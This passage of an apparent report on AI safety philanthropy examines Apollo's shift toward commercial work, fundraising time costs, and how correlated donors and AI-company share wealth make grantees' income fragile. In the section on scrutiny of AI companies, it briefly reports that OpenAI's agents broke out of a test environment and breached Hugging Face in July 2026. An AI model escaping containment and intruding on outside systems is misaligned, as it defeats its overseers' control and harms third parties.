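Apollo still does both kinds of work. In November 2026 it urged policymakers to find out more about how AI companies hand work over to AI, and in December it published research on which training pressures make unwanted traits more common. But Hobbhahn, the chief executive, now leads monitoring and product, while Alexander Meinke heads research, and the product takes up much of Hobbhahn's limited attention. Apollo could make any change in the balance easier to see by publishing the share of its staff and spending that goes to research with no commercial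 use.

### Who keeps the gains?

Donors helped build the skills and reputation that made Apollo attractive to investors, so to some extent they subsidized a private company. Apollo did not necessarily treat them unfairly, though. A donor who wanted better tests for scheming still benefits if the company produces them. Apollo had also said publicly since 2023 that it might become a PBC, and it says it was open with foundations about this throughout. Donors who supported it because it was a nonprofit have more reason to be disappointed.

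Before making a grant, a funder that worries about this could ask the project to agree that a charity will receive shares, much as Ought did, if the project becomes a company. The funder would still get no shares, but some of the profits would go to charity.

When Coefficient funds companies, it has another way to keep the gains in philanthropy. It invests in some for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, and in October 2026 it announced that it would normally donate the shares it receives to the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which provides mosquito nets. AMF's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) says Coefficient will donate the shares immediately, so that by default neither it nor Good Ventures keeps a financial interest in the companies. This is meant to keep Coefficient's AI policy work independent of companies that the policy could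 affect.

According to Manifund, Coefficient expects to invest hundreds of millions of dollars this way by the end of 2027, although it will still give mainly through grants. AMF has warned its donors that the shares will not produce cash for some time.

Giving away the shares removes the most direct conflict of interest, but Coefficient could still benefit indirectly. It has supported AMF for 15 years. If the shares became worth $100 million, it might give AMF less and have more to spend elsewhere. Coefficient also keeps some influence over the company, which hopes Coefficient will invest again.

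The policy does not return profits to AI safety either. If Coefficient invests in an evaluator that becomes very valuable, the gains will by default pay for mosquito nets. Nonprofits doing research that nobody will buy would still have to ask Coefficient for a grant.

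## What fundraising costs in staff time

Staff at a nonprofit that wants more donors have to ask more people for money, and the time this takes varies widely. BlueDot estimates that an application for up to $20,000 takes about 15 minutes, while Australian medical researchers spent an average of 34 working days on each proposal to their main government funder.

### How the sources compare

Most of the figures below come from Manifund's bulletin, which collects what funders say about their own processes. "Est." marks a rough estimate, and a dash means the bulletin lists no reporting terms.

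| Source | Typical sum | Time to apply or campaign | Time to decision | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | up to $20,000 | about 15 minutes | 5 days on average | — |
| BlueDot Seed Grants | $20,000 to $200,000 | about 45 minutes | about 4 weeks | — |
| grantmaking.ai, 2026 round | $5,000 to $50,000 | est. 10 to 20 hours | 15 days after the priority deadline (target) | Brief public update each quarter |
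| Falcon Fund, on Manifund | $25,000 to $150,000 | est. 10 to 20 hours | about a week | — |
| GTR AI Safety Fund (Berlin) | not published | 1 to 3 pages and a CV, est. 10 to 20 hours | first reply within 21 days (target) | — |
| Transformative AI Fund | $10,000 to $150,000 | est. 10 to 20 hours | 6 to 8 weeks | — |
| Coefficient Giving, open calls | $1.7M average for its AI fund in 2025 | est. 20 to 80 hours | within 3 months | — |
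| SFF main round, once a year | $549,000 average in 2026 | est. 20 to 40 hours | about 5 months in 2026 | — |
| Alignment Project (UK) | £50,000 to £1M | 1,200 words, then a full proposal over 4 weeks | nearly 7 months | Monthly claims, with timesheets |
| Public appeal (MIRI, Lightcone) | $1.4M to $1.8M | est. 550 hours | gifts arrive throughout | Public accounts and answers to donors |

The application forms that take the least time to fill out lead to the smallest grants. BlueDot's grants outside its Seed program have averaged about $7,200, so a group that needs $1 million a year can't cover its budget with them.

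Decisions can also take longer than funders say. The Transformative AI Fund warns applicants that its replies are currently slower than usual. Schmidt Sciences promised summer 2026 decisions on two AI safety calls but had named no winners by November 1. A group that can't count on a decision date has to do the extra work of approaching other funders while it waits.

Application forms are also only part of fundraising. Six of the 13 funders in Manifund's table take general applications. They expect to give about $142 million in 2026, which is 17% of the money from funders other than Coefficient. Most of the others look for grantees themselves. Macroscopic, for example, accepts emailed proposals from anyone but doesn't respond to most of them. To reach these funders, a group's leaders need introductions, calls and a reputation, and the hours those take are much harder to count than the hours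 spent on forms.

The estimate for a public appeal assumes that two people work on it full-time for two months, a total of 550 hours. If the appeal raises $1.5 million, it brings in about $2,700 an hour. But a group without MIRI's or Lightcone's audience could spend the same time and raise a small fraction of that amount.

Fees and contracts are not in the table because their main cost is doing the work that the customer has paid for.

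### The arithmetic of one competition

The launch post for grantmaking.ai's $1 million round in summer 2026, *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, invited individuals as well as organizations to apply and made most of each application public. According to Manifund, 33 of 581 applicants won grants averaging $30,303, so the round paid out about $1,720 per application.

Nobody has published how long the applications took, so the table shows results for 10 and 20 hours per application. The calculations use a working year of 1,650 hours and a value of $50 for each hour.

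| | 10 hours each | 20 hours each |
|---|---|---|
| Total time for all applicants | 5,810 hours | 11,620 hours |
| In working years | 3.5 | 7 |
| Grant money per hour | $172 | $86 |
| Value of the time, as a share of the $1M | 29% | 58% |

Almost no applicant got the average return. If the winners each spent 10 hours applying, they earned about $3,000 an hour, while the other 548 applicants got nothing. The odds also varied widely. The organizers screened out 143 applications, and reviewers endorsed 91. If all the winners were among those 91, an endorsed project had a 36% chance of winning, and its application was worth about $11,000 on average. A strong group may therefore be right to apply to a competition with an overall success rate of only 6%.

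Ten hours per application may also be too high an estimate. Someone asking for $5,000 to continue an existing project could have finished the form in an afternoon, and it had a field for pasting in earlier applications. If each application took two hours, the return would be $860 an hour.

The $1 million would have gone to somebody however many hours people spent applying. For the field as a whole, those hours were worthwhile only if they helped the reviewers choose better projects, led to better plans, or produced reusable applications.

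Other open competitions have similar odds. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports 42 grants from 654 applications to the blogger Scott Alexander's grant program, which funds many causes. The Corrigibility Research Fund, a Lightcone program for research on AI systems that accept correction, gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round, or less than $1,320 per applicant.

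### What researchers found when they measured

The best evidence on application time comes from academic science. *On the time spent preparing grant proposals* (Herbert, Barnett and colleagues, 2013) examines one round of Australia's main medical research grants. The study surveyed researchers just after the deadline, before anyone knew the results, and matched 285 researchers' answers to the outcomes of 632 proposals.

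A new proposal took 38 working days on average, and a resubmitted one took 28. All 3,727 proposals in the round took an estimated 550 working years, at a salary cost of AU$66 million, equal to 14% of the funder's budget. The funder accepted 731 proposals, so researchers collectively spent about 173 working days for each grant.

Proposals that took more time were no more likely to succeed. Each extra 10 days of a lead researcher's time was associated with a 9% lower chance of success, although the range of uncertainty included no effect. Effort may still help, since weak ideas may take longer to write up. But the result suggests that a group with a decent proposal should stop polishing it sooner than it might like.

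*To Apply or Not to Apply* (von Hippel and von Hippel, 2015) surveyed American scientists, 113 astronomers and 82 psychologists, who had applied for federal grants. The average proposal took 116 hours from the lead investigator and 55 from colleagues, and again the time spent was unrelated to success. Applicants asked for about $596,000 on average. If one in five succeeded and received the full amount, each hour of writing brought in about $700. That is at least four times the return in the grantmaking.ai table, even though the proposals took far longer, because the grants were much larger and the odds were better.

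*The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review* (Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues, 2026), a newer British study, suggests that these costs are fairly typical of large public funders. Lead investigators spent a median of 25 days on an application. The whole process cost 3% of the amount requested, or 13% of the money awarded, since the success rate was 23%. Applicants bore 89% of that cost. Only 9% of the applicants contacted for the main survey replied, and those with strong feelings about the process may have been more likely to reply.

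These figures probably overstate the time an AI safety group spends on each application. The Australian proposals ran to 80 to 120 pages, nine of which contained the key scientific case, whereas a GTR application is three pages at most. But the studies count only the time spent preparing proposals, not courting donors or reporting to them, and Herbert and colleagues did not count help from administrative staff. In a small nonprofit, the researchers usually do these tasks, which a university has a grants office to handle.

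### Replacing one grant with ten

Suppose a five-person group is funded by a single $1 million grant and wants to replace it with ten grants of $100,000. Assume that renewing the large grant takes 80 hours of writing and 40 hours of meetings, reports and bookkeeping, while each small grant needs 20 hours of meetings, reports and bookkeeping. Assume also that the first small application takes 40 hours to write and each later one takes 15, because the group can reuse material, and that one in three small applications succeeds.

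| | One grant of $1M | Ten grants of $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 1 | 30 |
| Writing | 80 hours | 475 hours |
| Meetings, reports and bookkeeping | 40 hours | 200 hours |
| Total | 120 hours | 675 hours |
| Share of all staff time | 1.5% | 8% |
| Share of the founder's time, if the founder does it all | 7% | 41% |

The bottom row matters most to a small group. It has no development staff (professional fundraisers), and donors to a young organization give largely because of their confidence in its founder, so they want to talk to the founder, who is often also its best researcher. A 50-person organization raising ten grants of $1 million could spend the same 675 hours, but that would be less than 1% of its staff time.

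The assumption about reusing material may be too generous. In *If You Can't Measure It, You Can't Manage It*, a scientist who tracked the time spent on proposals found that each took 80 to 100 hours, and that reusing an old one saved almost no time. The Australian researchers saved about a quarter of the time when they resubmitted. If the group also saved only a quarter, the ten grants would take 1,110 hours, or two thirds of the founder's year.

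The success rate matters even more. In the American survey, 17 of 35 scientists who had recently won a grant won another, compared with 1 of 15 without a recent grant. The sample is tiny, but a new group with the lower success rate would need about 150 applications to win its ten grants, and it would run out of funders long before then. Even 30 applications is more than the field's open programs could take, so many of the ten grants would have to come from individuals and regrantors.

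Whether the extra fundraising is worthwhile depends on how secure the big grant is. The group's time costs about $121 an hour, so the extra 555 hours in the table cost about $67,000, or 7% of its budget. If the group would lose a year's work by losing its only donor, the extra fundraising is worthwhile once the chance of losing that donor is above 7% a year. This assumes that the ten new donors would not leave together.

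AI safety leaders seldom publish the hours they spend on fundraising. The closest thing is a general complaint from Lightcone Commons that getting funded often means applying to dozens of funders and reframing the project for each. Lightcone Commons also says the average charitable application takes more than six months to process, which is longer than most of the times in the first table. It runs a platform meant to solve this problem, so it has a reason to emphasize the problem.

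Some people stop applying. A department head in the American survey wrote, "I don't feel that it is worth my time to apply." If people who feel this way leave the field, counts of hours spent on applications won't include the work lost.

### Shorter forms and shared applications

The Australian evidence on whether shorter application forms save time is mixed. One small health research program asked for short proposals and decided within six to eight weeks. *Streamlined research funding using short proposals and accelerated peer review* reports that its applicants spent about seven days on average applying, a fifth of the time the national scheme took.

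Even so, in the first round, 74 eligible applicants spent an average of 6.8 days each competing for AU$275,000. At the daily salary cost in Herbert and colleagues' study, the applicants' time was worth about AU$262,000, almost as much as the funding on offer. The true figure is lower if some of those days weren't full working days, but a short application form doesn't make a small, crowded competition efficient.

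The national scheme also removed some fields from its online form. Medical Xpress' *Grant preparation blowout despite simplified NHMRC process* (2015) reports that after this change, researchers spent 614 working years applying in 2014, up from 574 in 2012. The total may have risen because more people applied, or because applicants spent the time they saved polishing the rest of their applications. Applicants are competing, so each has a reason to keep working as long as the others do.

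Another remedy is for funders to ask for a short application first, and a full proposal only from those who pass. The time saved depends on how many applicants the funder rejects at the first stage. If that stage takes a quarter as long as a full proposal, rejecting 30% of applicants saves only 5% of the total time. Rejecting 87%, as UK AISI did in the Alignment Project, saves about 62%. The first stage may also take more work than it appears. British health researchers interviewed for *An in-depth exploration of researcher experiences of time and effort* said they had to settle much of the research plan, and get approvals, before the first stage.

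A common application deals with the problem more directly, because one form can reach many funders. A group that would otherwise spend 15 hours applying to each of six funders would save 75 hours. Lightcone Commons offers one for AI safety, and its first round also included live applications from Manifund, grantmaking.ai and the Long-Term Future Fund. An applicant who wasn't funded in the $1 million grantmaking.ai round could therefore be considered in a $45 million round without writing anything new. Applications stay open for later rounds, and applicants can update them at any time.

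Shared evaluation saves donors time too. In *Lightcone Commons*, Oliver Habryka estimates that a donor who already trusts an evaluator could decide in two or three hours. A donor who first has to choose which evaluators to trust should allow about 10 hours, and one who wants to choose projects personally about 50. The time donors save could matter more to grantees than the shorter form, since a busy donor with two hours to spare might otherwise give nothing.

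Easier applications also attract more applicants. If a form takes half as long and twice as many people fill it in, applicants spend the same total time and reviewers have twice as much to read. A common form also doesn't replace the conversations that lead to most large grants. Funders could save grantees more time by also accepting a common report. The public quarterly updates that grantmaking.ai requires would give most other donors the information they need, and a group with ten grants could then write four reports a year instead of 40.

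### Hiring a fundraiser

A professional fundraiser rarely makes sense for a group of five. One would cost $120,000 a year, which is 12% of a $1 million budget and nearly twice the $67,000 of extra staff time in the example. The founder would still have to join the calls. For an organization with a $10 million budget, the same hire would take 1.2% of the budget and could free its leaders for several months of other work.

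A small group could instead hire someone for the weeks around its main deadlines, or share a fundraiser with other groups. Four groups could each pay $30,000 for a quarter of the fundraiser's time. They would have to agree on a rule for when two of them want to approach the same donor, which would happen often in a field with so few large donors.

### Does asking make a group think better?

Some people consider fundraising work a benefit in itself. Donors who don't know a group will ask what it would do with extra money, how much it already has, and how anyone could tell whether it was succeeding. A group that has relied on one friendly program officer may never have written down its answers.

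A regrantor for the FTX Future Fund offered to cover up to half of Manifold Markets' $2 million seed round if the company raised the other half elsewhere. Manifold had to learn to pitch to ordinary Silicon Valley investors, which helped it when the Future Fund collapsed.

Scientists also report that applying for grants is useful. In the British study, 80% of applicants said it sharpened their thinking at least somewhat, and 85% said it helped them find collaborators. But von Hippel and von Hippel found that the perceived benefits were modest and unrelated to how many grants people applied for or how long they spent writing. This suggests that the benefits don't come from repetition.

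A group may have to work out its plans to write its first serious application, but by the tenth it is mostly rewording them for another funder. Explaining the same project ten ways can make a group's thinking worse if the group starts to believe whichever version raised the most money. A group that wants its plans scrutinized could get much of that scrutiny by publishing one detailed proposal and answering criticism of it, which would take far less time than writing 30 applications.

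## Do the donors rise and fall together?

Ten grants are worth the extra fundraising only if the ten donors don't all leave at once. Many AI safety funders are correlated donors, meaning that their giving tends to rise or fall together because they share sources of wealth, advisers or worries about their reputation. A group that relies on such donors can lose most of its income in a month, even if it has many of them.

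### Why ten donors can be worse than two

A concentration index measures dependence better than a count of donors does. The index is the sum of the squares of each donor's share of income. It equals 1 for a single donor and 0.1 for ten equal donors. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal donors that would produce the same concentration.

A group that received $400,000 a year from Coefficient and $200,000 each from SFF, Anthropic employees and the British government would have an index of 0.4² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.28, counting the employees as one donor. That is the same as having 3.6 equal donors. For the whole field, Manifund's figures give an index of 0.54 in 2025 and about 0.33 in 2026. At the 2026 figure, the 13 funders in its table spread the risk about as well as three equal ones.

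The index ignores connections between donors. Suppose *n* donors each give the same amount on average. Let *s* be the relative spread of each donor's giving (the standard deviation divided by the average), and *r* the correlation between any two of them, which is 0 if they vary independently and 1 if they move in lockstep. The relative spread of the group's total income is then:

*s* × √(1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)*r*)

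As the group adds donors, the first term under the square root shrinks toward zero, but the second approaches *r*. The table shows the result when *s* is 0.5.

| Number of donors | Independent (*r* = 0) | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.39 |

Two independent donors give a group steadier income than a hundred donors whose giving has a correlation of 0.6. SFF's yearly totals from 2023 to 2026 ($33 million, $41 million, $35 million and $64 million) have a spread (standard deviation divided by the mean) of about 0.3. A single grantee's income from SFF varies more, because it may get nothing even in a year when SFF gives a lot, so a spread of 0.5 is plausible for one grantee.

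The risk of closing depends even more on correlation. Suppose each donor has a 10% chance of leaving in any year. A group with ten independent donors would lose at least half of them about once in 600 years. Now suppose that in 60% of years all ten make the same decision, which gives a correlation of 0.6. The chance of losing at least half rises to 6% a year, compared with 10% for a group with one donor.

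Nobody has measured *r* for AI safety funders, and it probably depends on what goes wrong. A stock market crash, a bad review and a public scandal would each affect a different set of donors.

### FTX: one fortune behind many grants

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Its Future Fund had let many regrantors choose projects, but this didn't protect their grantees because all the money came from the same source. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, the collapse hurt nonprofits that had counted on promised grants, and the bankruptcy led to clawbacks of grants the fund had already paid. Three years later, Lightcone's settlement was still reducing its grants from SFF.

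Groups that had never taken FTX money suffered too. People had left their jobs to start AI safety organizations while funding was plentiful, and they now competed for what remained. Meta's shares, the basis of Moskovitz's fortune, also lost almost two thirds of their value in 2022. Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments on catastrophic risks that November, the same month FTX collapsed, so grantees had trouble with two seemingly separate sources of money at once.

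Cryptocurrency still matters to some groups, and MIRI blamed low cryptocurrency prices for part of its uncertainty in 2025. *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026), from the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻, reports that Anthropic's shares hit a record in early December 2026. According to a headline beside that report, Bitcoin fell by more than 8% the same week. The wealth of cryptocurrency donors and AI donors may therefore move partly independently, though one week is weak evidence.

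### The money in AI company shares

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. All seven of its co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Estimates of what that is worth have changed quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Basis | Founders' pledges |
|---|---|---|
| February | Company valued at $380 billion | $38 billion |
| October | Latest private share price | nearly $80 billion |
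| November 18 | Offer price of $83 | $112 billion |
| Late November | Low of $73.85 | about $100 billion |
| December 4 | $114.44 | about $154 billion |

The first estimate comes from Transformer, and the second from Sataua's *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (2026). The last two rows are the November 18 figure scaled by the share price, with the low taken from AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). The pledges quadrupled in value in under ten months, although no founder had promised a larger percentage. They also lost about $12 billion within days of the offering, which is more than six times what Manifund expects all AI safety funders to give in 2026.

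The pledges aren't legally binding. Anthropic's prospectus calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent and leaves the timing, amounts and recipients open (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show*). The 846.8 million shares that Anthropic has already put into its Public Benefit Fund are a firmer commitment. They make up about 5% of the company and were worth about $97 billion at the December 4 price.

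Anthropic's employees are a third source. The company matches their donations at up to 3 to 1, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reported that staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. Most of their wealth therefore still depended on the share price.

OpenAI has not yet gone public. It filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026 without setting a date, according to CNA's *OpenAI files for US IPO after Anthropic* (2026). In August its finance chief told staff that it would list in 2027 or sooner (Dina (2026), *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). The OpenAI Foundation, which owns about a quarter of the company, had already approved more than $750 million in grant agreements across all its programs by late September and paid out nearly $200 million. AI safety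 groups still have no way to apply.

The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* describes the best-known estimate of future giving. In May, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe put the charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees at about $370 billion. Spending 10% a year would release $37 billion. Alexander Berger of Coefficient uses a similar figure, $40 billion, which depends on both companies going public. Ransohoff's total excludes donations by OpenAI's staff, for which there is no good estimate.

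Most of this money will go to other causes, such as health. But if 5% of the $40 billion went to AI safety, that would be $2 billion a year, slightly more than the field expects from all funders in 2026. If other funders kept giving at their present rate, about $1.6 billion a year, shares in two AI companies would provide 56% of the total, and the field would depend on AI company money instead of Facebook money.

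Some of the older donors also have ties to these shares. Moskovitz joined Tallinn, Schmidt and Macroscopic in Anthropic's 2021 investment round. If they all kept their stakes, a fall in Anthropic's value would shrink their fortunes at the same time. Epoch's own investments in AI stocks could also fall just when its donors have less to give.

If AI improves faster than expected, donors' AI shares will probably rise, and safety groups will have more money when they need it most. But a price war or a serious accident could also make those shares fall while the models remained as dangerous as before.

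Clawbacks are also less likely than they were with FTX. Transformer cites the donor Jeff Kaufman, who argues that even if the whole AI industry collapsed, nobody would reclaim gifts of legitimately earned shares. But a crash would reduce future donations, and grantees that expand based on pledges, as some did in 2022, may then have to lay off people they have just hired.

### SFF's second funder

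Until 2026, SFF distributed only Jaan Tallinn's money, so it was an obvious second source for a group that depended on Coefficient. Dustin Moskovitz then joined Tallinn in funding SFF's 2026 main round, which recommended $63.13 million across 115 grants. Tallinn supplied $34.10 million and Moskovitz $29.03 million, or 46% of the total.

Tallinn contributed almost the same amount as the $34.33 million SFF recommended in 2025. Almost all of SFF's growth therefore came from another donor, whose fortune already finances Coefficient. That donor's other giving outside Coefficient, including $10 million to MIRI and a contribution to Lightcone Commons, has the same effect on groups that apply to several funders.

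If the imaginary group's Coefficient grant is all Good Ventures money and its SFF grant splits in the same proportion as the whole round, Moskovitz supplies $492,000 of the group's $1 million and Tallinn only $108,000. The index rises from 0.28 to 0.33, and the equivalent number of equal donors falls from 3.6 to 3.0.

Different people still evaluate the group for an SFF grant. SFF used 12 part-time recommenders in 2026, and they can support an organization that Coefficient's staff have rejected. This protects a grantee from one program officer's mistake, but not from Moskovitz losing money or deciding to give it elsewhere.

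Adding a second funder also didn't make SFF more predictable. It had estimated that one part of the round, the Freedom Track, would distribute $2 million to $4 million, but the track's recommendations totaled $31.22 million. SFF's chief executive admitted that the process had caused confusion and delays, and that some applications its evaluators had recommended did not go forward.

### Funders who ask the same people

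Donors with separate fortunes provide less diversification if the same few people advise them. Lowe Lundin runs the Transformative AI Fund and is also an evaluator for Lightcone Commons. Caleb Parikh advises the fund and is also a Lightcone Commons evaluator. JueYan Zhang, who runs AISTOF, sits on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety program. Michael Belinsky led that program until July 2026, when he left for the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation also hired a senior grantmaker from Coefficient to work on curing diseases. According to The Next Web, Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation share information with each other.

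Funders in a small field naturally share advice, since an experienced grantmaker may know things that a new donor would take months to learn. But shared advice also makes it more likely that a good project rejected by one funder will be rejected by the rest. Suppose an evaluator wrongly rejects 20% of good projects. Five funders using five independent evaluators would all reject a good project about once in 3,000 times, while five funders following the same evaluator would all reject it one time in five.

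New donors from AI companies could reduce this problem by making their own decisions. But they have demanding jobs, and Coefficient, Longview and the Effective Institutions Project all offer to help donors like them give. Transformer points out that these employees won't correct Coefficient's blind spots if they let Coefficient decide for them.

### Funders who fear the same headlines

Donors can also avoid the same grantees even when their wealth and advisers are separate. Good Ventures stopped funding several controversial areas, the Centre for Effective Altruism worried about the risks of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants, and Lightcone expected similar caution from the EA Infrastructure Fund. Each funder had its own reasons, but a controversial group could have lost funding from all three.

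SFF has become more cautious too. The company that runs its grant process says it does not want to recommend work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI. In 2026 it set up a panel of nine outside organizations to comment on 30 to 35 disputed grants. The four it has named are the Center for AI Safety, CHAI, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. The panel has no veto, although SFF's staff wrongly suggested it did in earlier messages.

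Asking outsiders for advice is a reasonable way to handle a difficult grant, but it means that a group's reputation among a few established organizations can affect its chances with both of SFF's funders. When SFF withdrew the rest of John Wentworth's grant over public statements, it said "the Funders" would not pay it. A researcher funded by both Tallinn and Moskovitz could lose both sources of money through one announcement.

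Reputational fears affect some grantees much more than others. A group that studies how neural networks represent information will rarely embarrass anyone, so its donors' decisions may be nearly independent in this respect. PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt AI development, is much more vulnerable. Its director, Holly Elmore, has publicly accused Coefficient of refusing to fund it in order to serve Anthropic's interests. Whether or not that is true, Transformer says PauseAI and MIRI are unlikely to receive much money from Anthropic shares.

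If the imaginary group caused a scandal that drove away Coefficient, SFF and the Anthropic employees together, it would lose 80% of its income. Treating the three as one donor gives an index of 0.68, the same as having 1.5 equal donors.

### Can AI wealth pay for scrutiny of AI companies?

Donor-funded nonprofits already investigate serious incidents at AI companies. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face in July 2026, Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's premises. Redwood depends on Coefficient, so for now its money comes mainly from wealth made at Facebook. The Next Web argues that as AI company shares become the next big source of donations, funding for independent scrutiny of these companies will rise and fall with their value.

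An AI company might also escape criticism without anyone asking to be spared. If its employees donate to groups whose work they find sensible, then even if every donor is sincere, groups that evaluate models or do research the company can use would grow, while groups that want to stop the company would stay small.

In February 2026, Anthropic recommended in its policy that companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and said the reviewers should have no financial interest in Anthropic. But Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the policy and had earlier co-founded Open Philanthropy, acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for potential reviewers.

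There are three main replies:

- **Employees disagree with one another.** Anthropic has thousands of them, and some are critical of the company, so they are unlikely to punish a grantee together. But their differences don't stop their shares from falling on the same day.
- **Independent funds can choose the grantees.** If an employee gives to a pooled fund, the grantee needn't know whose money it received, and the employee needn't approve of its work. The fund's managers still have to keep their donors happy, however, and a few popular funds would make the shared-advice problem worse.
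- **Donors can sell their shares first.** Once an employee has sold $1 million of shares and put the cash in a donor-advised fund, that money no longer depends on the company. The employee probably still owns other shares, though, and may want to keep the job.

For grantees worried about a crash, the best of these remedies is for employees to sell their shares early, but many employees seem reluctant. Transformer reported during a $6 billion share sale in early 2026 that buyers were struggling to find willing sellers. Employees who expect the shares to rise have a legitimate reason to wait, since they may have more to give later.

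Grantees can also limit whose money they accept. In March 2026 METR told Transformer that it took no money from AI companies, their executives, or people it worked with directly on major risk decisions. It now also rules out gifts from any employee of a frontier AI company, according to its donation page. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, turns down employees' gifts too. The Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI had no published policies on such gifts in March.

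### Astralis: a pool that excludes AI companies

A funder can refuse such money on behalf of its grantees. The Astralis Foundation, a British nonprofit with a Swedish sister foundation, turns down gifts from the big AI companies and their employees, according to Manifund. It also refuses money from governments and from parties involved in AI policy. It has more than a dozen donors in several countries and says none of them dominates.

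In its first 18 months, Astralis raised more than $30 million and distributed it to over 15 grantees. In the first part of 2026, up to August, it mobilized more than $60 million. It focuses on Europe and Asia, including China, and is considering work on oversight of AI companies. Its grantees include the Singapore AI Safety Hub and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance.

Pooling donations makes the fund's income steadier. If 12 equal, independent donors each had a spread of 0.5, their total would have a spread of only 0.14. But each grantee still depends on a single decision by Astralis. Astralis's rules guard against AI companies' influence better than they guard against staff mistakes.

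The rules, as Manifund describes them, also don't mention investors who own AI shares. Astralis quotes the German technology investor Jan Beckers on its homepage, and Beckers has committed €50 million to the GTR AI Safety Fund over three to seven years. A group that receives money from both Astralis and the GTR fund might ask whether Beckers gives to Astralis too.

### The least connected money

The ratings below are rough, because few donors publish what they own or whose advice they take.

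| Source | Tie to AI shares | Tie to the usual judges | What it demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government grants | Weak | Moderate, through advisers | Timesheets, audits and often payment in arrears |
| Foundations with old, diversified endowments | Weak to moderate | Weak | A project that fits their existing programs |
| Astralis | Unclear | Moderate | An introduction, and usually work in Europe or Asia |
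| Small donors | Moderate | Moderate | An audience and public explanations |
| Customers outside AI safety | Weak to moderate | Weak | A product worth buying |
| SFF | Moderate | Moderate | An application, and patience with its timetable |
| AI company employees | Very strong | Moderate to strong | No formal terms, but a possible loss of credibility |

Donors who are new to AI safety can still depend on AI wealth. MacKenzie Scott, one of the Audacious Project's donors, made her fortune from Amazon shares, and Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic. Google owns about 14%, so a charity endowment that holds ordinary American stocks also has some exposure to Anthropic. *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (Dina, 2026) reports that the fall, on Anthropic's second day of trading, was part of a wider sell-off in AI shares.

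A small independent donor can steady a group's income more than a large donor whose giving is correlated with an existing donor's. If two donors supply shares *w* and 1 − *w* of the income, the spread of the total is *s* × √(*w*² + (1 − *w*)² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*r*), where *s* is the spread of each donor's giving and *r* is the correlation between them. With *s* at 0.5, a second donor who supplies half the budget but has a correlation of 0.6 with the first lowers the spread from 0.50 to 0.45. An independent donor who supplies only 20% lowers it to 0.41. A group choosing between applications should give some weight to this, even if the independent donor's form takes longer.

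Government grants look best on this measure, but they are hard to use in an emergency. If the imaginary group lost its three private funders, it would still have $200,000 a year from the British government. But the grant would only reimburse spending on its approved project, and the group could not use it to find new donors. To survive on the grant, the group would need unrestricted savings from before the private funders left.
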